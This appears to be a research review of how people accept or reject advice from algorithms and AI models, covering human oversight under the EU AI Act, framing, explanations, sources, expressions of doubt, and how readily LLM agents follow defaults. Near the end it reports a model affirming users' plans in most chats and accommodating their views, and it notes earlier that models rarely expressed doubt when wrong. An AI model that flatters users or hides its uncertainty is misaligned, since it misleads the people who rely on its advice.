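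| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the calculation above, because overrides add little if a person can't tell weak recommendations from strong ones. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so their ability to choose between their own answer and the AI's mattered a lot.

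The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In tasks such as writing or making images, they did better by 0.19, but that gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in studies from 2022–23 alone, so the average loss might have depended on older systems.

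Later evidence makes that less likely. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same research group, updated the results using an automated method. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effects, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 across 171. The earlier studies had mostly involved AI that doesn't generate content. The margins of error for the earlier and updated estimates of the shortfall overlap, so they don't show that it has grown.

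*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of medical diagnosis by Goh and colleagues (2024). Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors chose what to ask it, so some of the gap between 76% and 92% may come from how they used it rather than from rejecting its advice.

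These comparisons cover only what the researchers measured, usually accuracy or quality. They also use whichever did better alone, the person or the machine, as the baseline, and an organisation may not know in advance which that will be. If the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone may matter more.

### The European rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets human oversight rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, courts and medical devices. Investment robo-advisers are not on its list of high-risk uses. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to remain aware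 of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

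Giving people the formal power to override an algorithm does not ensure that they will use it well. Doctors used it badly with the kidney alerts, as did most of the bail judges. An overseer who receives a general warning about automation bias still doesn't know which outputs are wrong, and she might reject more good recommendations along with the bad. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are often unable to do what the policies expect. It also warns that the promise of oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable.

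The power to override is still worth having, because without it nobody could have rejected the faulty scores at the child welfare hotline. A system can be accurate on average and fail badly in circumstances its designers didn't foresee. But to use the power well, overseers need time to examine a case, information that the system lacks and some way to learn whether their past overrides were right. If a caseworker gets into trouble for mistaken overrides but not for following mistaken scores, she also has a reason to follow a score she disagrees with.

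## How presentation affects acceptance

An adviser can present the same recommendation in several ways. If only the description changes and the content stays fixed, the difference is one of framing in the strict sense. Suppose a saver who pays 4% of her salary into a pension gets advice to raise this to 10%. The adviser could write either of these sentences:

- Gain version: "If you save 10%, your pension will be £300 a month higher than if you stay at 4%."
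- Loss version: "If you stay at 4%, your pension will be £300 a month lower than if you save 10%."

Each sentence implies the other, but the saver may respond to them differently if she feels a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose she minds the cut in her take-home pay as much as she would enjoy an extra £400 a month in retirement. If she sees the £300 as a gain, it is too little to make up for the cut, and she stays at 4%. If she sees it as a loss, and losses count double for her, it matters as much as a £600 gain, and she moves to 10%.

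The loss version would be just as persuasive if 10% were bad advice, for instance because she should be paying off a high-interest loan. A frame can therefore raise acceptance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

### Framing and new information

If the adviser also tells the saver that her employer matches contributions up to 10% of pay, or that he is only 60% sure that 10% suits her, she learns something she could not have worked out from the recommendation. If she then changes her mind, the reason may be the new information rather than the wording. Explanations, sources and confidence figures usually add information too, so experiments on them are not strict tests of framing.

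Even when two versions of advice seem to say the same thing, people may draw conclusions from how the adviser words it. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein found that people draw conclusions from a policymaker's choice of default in a similar way. The saver may take the loss version as a sign that the adviser considers 4% dangerously low.

### Explaining a robo-adviser's recommendation

People might accept a recommendation more readily if they knew the reasons for it. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, tested this with clients of a French robo-adviser who were investing their own money. Clients answered questions about their finances, plans and attitude to risk, and an algorithm used the answers to recommend a risk score from 2 to 10. A score of 2 meant 15% in shares, 15% in bonds and the rest in a fund that protects capital, while a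 score of 10 meant 100% in shares. Clients could accept the recommended score or open a panel and choose another.

The experiment randomly assigned users to see the recommended score alone or with a bar chart. The chart described the typical person with that score: how long she planned to invest, how likely she was to need the money early, how she felt about risk and how much she could afford. Over 105 days, 3,856 users signed 4,645 contracts. They accepted the recommended score in 54.63% of contracts without the chart and 55.26% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these figures, runs from about −2 to +3.5 percentage points, so the chart may have had a small effect in either direction but probably not a large one.

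Clients overrode the recommendation in 2,093 contracts, choosing a riskier portfolio in 1,645 and a safer one in 448. The explanation did not detectably change the direction or size of these overrides. Acceptance was roughly 80–90% for most of the lower scores but below 50% for a score of 8 and below 40% for a score of 9. More than 70% of the clients who rejected a score of 8 chose 10 instead. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that many of them had already decided to hold only shares. A chart about the typical person with a score of 8 is of little use to such clients.

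The chart also showed only averages for everyone with the same score, so a client could not see which of her answers had produced her score. A more personal explanation might have had more effect.

Phone users had about 37% higher odds of accepting the recommendation than computer users. If half of computer users accepted, that would mean about 58% of phone users did. First-time users had about 39% higher odds of accepting than returning users. These are correlations, since the experiment did not control which device people used or whether they had used the company before. People who intend to compare portfolios may choose to use a computer, and some people may return because they were unhappy with an earlier recommendation.

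The analysis covers only signed contracts, because the company would not disclose how many people had started the process. If the chart led some sceptical clients to leave without signing, the analysis would miss them. The researchers also did not preregister the trial by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which is a particular reason for caution about results for subgroups. In one analysis, computer users who chose safer portfolios moved further from the recommendation if they had seen the chart, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for experience with the platform.

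The trial also could not measure whether the chart made clients better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, because nobody knows which clients received the right recommendation.

### Explanations that support right and wrong answers

Factual questions make this easier to measure. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with an answer from Theta, a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Participants saw some answers alone and others with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, which is probably why participants in the main study often found Theta's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones.

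| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 8.8 percentage points and of wrong answers by 6.7, averaged over the displays with and without sources. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones. ChatGPT could argue fluently for either, so a fluent explanation gave participants little help in deciding which answers to accept.

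Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers exposed the error by contradicting themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. However, the researchers had not planted the contradictions, and the comparison rests on only three questions. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so it's unclear from the experiment whether contradictions would also make people reject good advice.

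An explanation seems most useful when people can check it easily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone. A completed sudoku, for example, takes much less time to check than to solve. Checking a pension projection usually saves little work, because the saver would have to assess its assumptions about wages, returns and how long she will live.

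### Sources

Sources had a different effect from explanations. They raised acceptance of right answers by 4.0 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.0 points, averaged over displays with and without an explanation.

The benefit of sources took extra time. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants spent an average of 1.39 minutes on the question if they had sources and 0.89 minutes if they didn't. The benefit also depended on good sources, and these links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. This difference may partly arise because more careful people open links. Most of those who opened a link still answered incorrectly, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

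Sources also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer and no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. This could be dangerous if the sources are poor. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they did little to support the answer.

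### Expressing doubt

An adviser can also warn people that a recommendation may be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. In one of these three groups, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with doubt phrased in general terms, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third saw no expressions of doubt.

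| | Accepted the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (would have matched) | 74.2% |

Participants without AI did best, but the AI system was wrong half the time, and participants without it searched the internet for 92.9% of the questions. Those who saw the system's answers with no expression of doubt searched for only 19.1%.

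Comparing the two wordings is close to a strict test of framing, because both express doubt about the same answer. First-person doubt significantly affected acceptance and accuracy, while general doubt did not. But the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so this is weak evidence that the choice between "I" and "it" matters. Participants may also have inferred different things from the two wordings. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the general-doubt group, which more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting evidence.

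The researchers decided at random which answers would carry an expression of doubt, so it gave no clue to which ones were wrong. It still reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones:

| | Right answers accepted, without doubt | Right answers accepted, with doubt | Wrong answers accepted, without doubt | Wrong answers accepted, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person wording | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
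| General wording | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

A likely reason is that doubt led people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the answers with an expression of doubt and 23.0% of those without one. Searching can show whether an answer is right. But this breakdown was exploratory, and the differences between right and wrong answers are small.

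First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no doubt and 3.36 in the group that saw general doubt. A company that wants customers to return may therefore have a reason to avoid expressing doubt in the first person.

### When wording matches the model's confidence

Expressions of doubt should be more useful if they appear mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers can help identify these, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people could judge a model's accuracy from its wording alone.

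They measured two kinds of error. Calibration concerns whether confidence matches accuracy on average. The researchers put answers with similar confidence ratings into groups and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose someone gives 60 of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of those answers are right. She gives the other 40 a 50% chance, and half of those are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 percentage points.

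Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, and their ratings were less well calibrated than the models' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated how often the models were right.

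Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and there was no evidence that this difference reflected a real effect.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". To simulate a system whose wording reflects its confidence, they kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved. Unlike a longer explanation, the matched wording gave people useful new information, so it changed more than the framing.

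It did not help them answer more questions correctly. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to the same questions was right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not tell them which of the other three was right. They might have done better if they could have looked up the answer or asked an expert.

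The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, so the gaps may differ in size for current models. Confidence wording helps only if a model uses it accurately. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the public models of the time seldom expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, the models got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong. The researchers also found that people whose ratings developers used to train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty, which may be one reason models avoided it.

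### Judging before or after seeing the advice

A saver who sees a recommendation to save 10% before she has thought about her budget may look for reasons why 10% would work. If she first writes down 4%, she will notice the disagreement, but she may also become attached to her own figure. Making a judgment before seeing the advice can protect people from bad advice, but it can also make them too resistant to good advice.

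Asking people to judge first is a type of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think through the decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis or name an alternative to it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI compared with showing explanations, but participants tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another finding from the same research, that people who are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking are more likely to over-rely on AI. These people may therefore have the most to gain from cognitive forcing and also be the most likely to resent it.

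Reducing over-reliance doesn't improve decisions if people reject too much good advice as a result. In an invented example, people who see the advice first accept 90% of right recommendations and 70% of wrong ones. If they judge first, they accept 80% and 40%. In a yes-or-no task, the share of correct decisions depends on how accurate the adviser is:

| Adviser is right | Advice first | Judgement first |
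|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 66% correct | 72% correct |
| 75% of the time | 75% correct | 75% correct |
| 90% of the time | 84% correct | 78% correct |

The same forcing step helps with a mediocre adviser and does harm with a very good one, even though over-reliance falls by 30 points in both cases. A study that reports only the fall in over-reliance can't show whether the step is worthwhile.

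Later evidence on forcing is mixed. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which questions prompting people to reason about a language model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. However, *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and warns of alert fatigue among doctors. These findings don't settle whether people can reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice.

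An extra step can also fail to make people scrutinize an answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT and then try the same questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected it in three, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. A step that seems careful can even make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues found that people accepted more replies unchanged, including faulty ones, after an assistant had asked them clarifying questions.

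### Which changes improve decisions

Whether a change in presentation improves decisions depends on the adviser's accuracy, *p*, as well as on the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task,

change in correct decisions = *p* × change in acceptance of right advice − (1 − *p*) × change in acceptance of wrong advice

Applied to the two experiments by Kim and colleagues, this gives:

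| Added to the answer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Improves decisions if the adviser is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +8.8 points | +6.7 points | more than 43% of the time |
| Sources | +4.0 points | −8.0 points | at any level of accuracy |
| First-person doubt | −3.0 points | −8.4 points | less than 74% of the time |
| General doubt | −11.7 points | −15.2 points | less than 57% of the time |

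The thresholds are only illustrations. Both experiments used hard questions and an adviser that was right half the time, and people may respond differently to a system they know is more accurate.

Even so, sources are the only change in the table that raised acceptance of correct advice and lowered acceptance of incorrect advice. They widened the gap between the two by 12 points, compared with about two for explanations and three to five for expressions of doubt. Explanations mostly made people accept more advice, and randomly placed doubt mostly made them accept less. Doubt that matches a model's real confidence is more promising because it helps people recognise which answers are likely to be wrong, but they still need a way to find better ones.

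Describing a recommendation in terms of gains or losses gives people no new way to assess it, so any effect on acceptance is unlikely to depend on whether the advice is good. Requiring people to make their own judgment before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance, but the case for doing so is much stronger when the adviser is unreliable.

Sources may help less with personal advice than with factual questions. The saver can follow a link to confirm that her employer matches contributions up to 10%, but she still has to decide whether she can afford to save that much.

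## Advice from conversational models

The saver could also ask a conversational model her question and tell it about her rent, her loan and her plans. *Large language models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, reports a UK survey in which 31% of regular users said they turned to the models for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems or getting help with decisions.

### What conversation changes

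A robo-adviser asks every client the same questions, but the user of a conversational model decides what to mention, so she partly determines what advice she gets. Two people with identical finances may get different recommendations if one asks "How much should I save?" and the other asks "Is 4% enough, given that I want to travel next year?", because the second question includes a figure and a reason to keep it low. A patient who leaves out an important symptom may get poor advice from a model that would have diagnosed her correctly from a full description.

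A model's influence is harder to measure when it shifts its advice toward the user's view. The weight of advice assumes that the adviser's figure doesn't depend on the user's. Suppose a model would recommend 10% to anyone who expressed no view, but recommends 6% to a saver who says she is thinking of 4%. If she settles on 5%, her weight is (5 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 0.5. Measured against the 10% she would otherwise have heard, it is 1/6, or about 0.17.

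The user can also object. If the saver replies that she can't afford 10%, the model may lower its figure because she has told it something relevant, or just because she disagreed. If she bargains the figure down to 5% and accepts that, she has by the usual count accepted the final recommendation in full, although she rejected the first one.

Conversational models usually give arguments for their recommendations, and people pay some attention to the quality of those arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice if its justifications were bad. This protects people only modestly, because a model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, as ChatGPT did in Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations.

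### Suggestions that work like defaults

The saver's current contribution rate of 4% is the default, since it stays in place if she closes the chat without doing anything. Within the conversation, however, the model's suggested 10% may influence her in some of the ways a default would. It looks like an endorsement, it gives her a reference point for judging other rates, and accepting it takes less effort than asking for alternatives. The first fund in a list of three has a similar advantage if she stops reading once she finds one that seems good enough.

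Callaway and colleagues (2023) tested suggestions in a game without a chatbot. Players chose between baskets containing different numbers of prizes, and had to spend points to see what was inside. In some rounds, a message at the start suggested one of six baskets and revealed its largest entry for free. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, reanalysed these data and estimated that people chose the suggested basket 37% of the time. The game picked that basket at random, so people would have chosen it about 17% of the time without a suggestion. When the message instead suggested a new basket after people had chosen, they switched to it 34% of the time.

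The free information caused some of this effect, so the experiment doesn't isolate the influence of the suggestion itself. The suggestions also made little difference to people's average earnings, which were about 172 points with an early suggestion and 171 with a late one or none.

The order in which a model lists options could affect which one people choose. An experimenter could test this by showing the same three funds in random order and checking whether people choose each fund more often when it comes first. The model's ranking may also depend on the order in which it receives the options, since Cherep and colleagues cite research in which models' answers to multiple-choice questions changed with the order of the options. A fund could then appear first in the model's list because the user mentioned it first.

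A finished plan is even more like a default. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants could accept an assistant's whole reply by selecting one statement, but to change it they had to select the paragraphs they disliked and write a request. Most of those who kept a faulty paragraph had probably missed the fault. Participants kept the paragraph in 92% of cases where they later reported noticing nothing wrong, and in 24% of cases where they reported noticing the problem.

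### Clarifying questions

When a request is incomplete, an assistant can ask about what is missing. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having half of their 180 participants answer two such questions before seeing a reply. Each task involved three smaller decisions, and the questions covered two of them. For example, someone choosing a smart lock might say whether she wanted to install it herself. The faulty reply matched that preference but proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the task required installation within one week.

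| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average confidence in using the reply unchanged | 61 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |

The questions raised acceptance of sound replies by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13, so people became only slightly better at telling the two apart. People were also more satisfied with the assistant, but their general trust in it did not change.

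Some of the added acceptance was reasonable, because the replies after the questions matched participants' stated tastes, while the other group got options chosen at random. But a better match on taste can't explain why people overlooked faults more often in the parts they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with a fault in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the fault was in the part no question had covered. In their written requests, they also identified the fault less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. A user who has told the assistant what she wants from the installation may assume that it has dealt with the installation properly.

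### How often people follow personal advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people to chat with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a question about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked about hobbies and interests with a chatbot that had no instructions to give advice. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to answer questions about what they had done and how they felt.

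In the advice groups, 75.6% reported having followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group.

The control figure shows how easily people can end up reporting that they followed a chatbot's advice. Even a chat about hobbies produces suggestions, and many of these may be pleasant to act on or things the person had planned anyway. Someone who already meant to see her doctor can truthfully report following advice to do so. The 16-point difference doesn't isolate the influence of the advice, because the two groups received different suggestions about different parts of their lives. Measuring that influence would require a group with the same problems and no adviser.

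The experiment gives better evidence about personalisation, because Luettgau and colleagues randomly varied whether the model had access to participants' personal details and survey answers. With access, 77.7% of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without, an estimated effect of about 4 percentage points with a plausible range from just above zero to 8. Instructing the model to give more actionable advice, or to take more care over safety, had no detectable effect on how many people followed its advice.

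People were most likely to follow advice on problems of medium severity, but 62% followed it even on the most severe problems. They were not detectably less likely to follow advice that was more consequential, harder to reverse or more time-consuming. These findings are correlational because assigning people serious problems would have been unethical.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in general well-being. Participants who discussed a personal problem felt temporarily worse, and at the follow-up they were doing no better or worse than those who had talked about hobbies. Those who received personalised advice reported higher well-being than those whose advice was not personalised. A single conversation may be too little to change how people feel about life in general, and advice can help someone write a better job application without making them happier. Still, the result means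 that a high rate of following advice is poor evidence that the advice helped.

The study also could not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, because personal problems rarely have a known right answer. Automated checks found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the model's messages and replaced it before participants saw it. Without these checks, 22 people would have received at least one such message. Advice that passes them can still be worse than what the person would have decided alone.

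### An experiment with real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed a decision directly instead of asking people about it afterwards. They entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how they would divide the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. About 420 of the 572 participants made this choice, and the rest served as human advisers.

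The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without an adviser. They told everyone truthfully which kind of adviser to expect. They gave the model and the human advisers similar instructions and did not ask either to encourage larger or smaller gifts. People in the two advice groups named a provisional amount before the chat.

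| | GPT-5.5 | Another person | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | £21.9–£29.7 | £24.5–£32.2 | £26.2–£34.5 |
| Adviser's words per chat | 525 | 65 | |
| Average length of chat | 4.1 minutes | 5.2 minutes | |
| Chats in which the adviser suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | |

The model gave more facts about the charity than the human advisers did, stated its own preference more often and was much more likely to give reasons. Participants also rated it more rational, trustworthy and convincing, by 0.9 to 1 standard deviation on each measure. But none of the differences in gifts between the three groups was statistically significant.

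Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. Maier and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who believed it, and the gifts still did not differ.

### What the Bayesian evidence shows

A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To distinguish the two, Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which they had not planned in advance:

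Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no difference / probability of the data if there is a difference

| Comparison | Bayes factor | Probability of no difference, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and no adviser | 2.37 | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 and another person | 5.21 | 84% |
| Another person and no adviser | 5.92 | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the Bayes factor. If a reader initially thought a difference was as likely as not, a Bayes factor of 2.37 implies a probability of 2.37 / (2.37 + 1), or 70%, that the model made no difference compared with having no adviser. This is weak evidence on the comparison that matters most for whether the model influenced people at all.

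The figures also depend on how large a difference one expects. The calculation assumed that any difference had a 50% chance of exceeding 0.71 standard deviations, or roughly £17 in this experiment. The data fit such large effects badly. A true difference of £3 or £4 could easily produce a Bayes factor in favour of no difference, because it is much closer to zero than to the differences expected under the alternative hypothesis.

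Compared with having no adviser, GPT-5.5 may have had no effect on gifts, or it may have cut them by as much as a third. The confidence interval for the effect, calculated from the published averages and test results, runs from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1.

Another weakness of the comparison with the unadvised group is that people in that group never named a provisional amount, so any difference could come from naming one as well as from the adviser. The comparison between the two advisers avoids this problem, but it can only show whether one had more influence than the other.

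Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. After talking to a human adviser, one person raised her gift by £72, while two others cut theirs by £97 and £56. Such large changes were rare, though. In the two advice groups, the provisional amounts accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in final gifts, so most people probably gave fairly close to their provisional amount.

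### Why a well-rated adviser may have little influence

People may rate an adviser highly because it agrees with them. GPT-5.5 affirmed the user's plan in 87% of chats and never challenged it outright, while human advisers affirmed it in 47%. An adviser that calls a planned £20 gift generous may seem sensible and trustworthy, but it gives the donor no reason to change the amount.

The two advisers also recommended similar amounts, which would leave even a more persuasive adviser little opportunity to produce a different result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.7, within £1 of the human advisers' average. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated its users' views. A model's answer to a single question can therefore be a poor guide to what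 it will recommend in a conversation.

The kind of decision may also have mattered. Learning how a charity protects people from malaria doesn't determine how much of a possible £97 someone would like to keep. Good arguments may have more effect when people are unsure of the facts than when they're weighing their own interests against other people's.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline without being told who had written them. The participants ranked advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. Nobody in the study followed the advice, so the rankings are only predictions of its benefits. GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5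 on every quality except avoiding flattery, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give advice that people rate more highly.

The donation results are compatible with the finding that three-quarters of people reported following GPT-4o's advice. If a model mostly recommends what its users were already inclined to do, they can follow its advice and still make much the same choices they would have made without it.

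### Wrong and unused medical advice

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One group got suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and the group that received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

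The physicians chose whether to consult the model, as they usually would in practice. The course evidently did not prevent all their errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap was harm. Suppose physicians would score 75 on their own, 80 with sound suggestions and 65 with flawed ones. The two groups in the trial would differ by 15 points, but only 10 of those points would be harm from the flawed suggestions. The other 5 would be the benefit of the sound ones. A third group with no access to the model would have made it possible to measure the harm and the benefit separately.

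Explanations may not keep people from accepting wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. It also cites a study in which explanations containing errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right, as happened with GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). *AI Consilium*, a 2025 trial by the same group, found that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than doctors without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with an AI system than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion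 or the second. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either later trial. Access to a model can therefore help doctors on average while they still reject, overlook or never ask for some of its good advice.

### When the model meets a default

A model can also fill in forms or make purchases for its user. It then encounters defaults itself, and it may follow them more readily than the user would. Cherep and colleagues gave the basket game to eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, and compared their choices with those of the human players. In some rounds, the game offered one basket as a default, which players could accept or decline.

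| | Chose the basket when it was not the default | Chose it when it was |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku | Similar to people | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Similar to people | 89–91% |

Accepting the default was usually a good policy in this game, because the default basket held the most prizes in total. When there was a default, GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 to 180 points and the human average from 161 to 175.

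People took early suggestions of a randomly chosen basket 37% of the time, while the models took them between 62% and 99% of the time. All the models scored significantly worse than people, although GPT-4o had matched the human score when there were no suggestions. A model or person that follows good and bad advice alike does only as well as the advice allows.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also follow defaults. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 simulated trips to an online grocery shop with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each item on the shopping list, the agent chose between two products. Without a default, the agent picked a given product about 50% of the time. When the shop had preselected that product, the agent kept it 92% of the time with step-by-step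 reasoning switched off and 86% with reasoning set to high.

When the shop labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction instead of preselecting it, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it, so reasoning did not make them harder to influence in general. Unlike preselection, that label contains information a careful shopper might want to use. The instructions also did not describe the user's tastes, so keeping the preselected product did her no obvious harm. In a tougher test, the shop would preselect something she had asked to avoid. The experiment had no human shoppers, so it can't show whether these newer models follow defaults more than people do.

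Small changes in wording can alter how strongly a model follows a default. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models choose a number from 0 to 30 in games about sharing resources, with one number already filled in. Telling a model to select whatever number it preferred weakened the default's effect. The same model could follow a default strongly under one wording and hardly at all under another, so a test with a single wording may be a misleading guide to how a model will behave on a real website.

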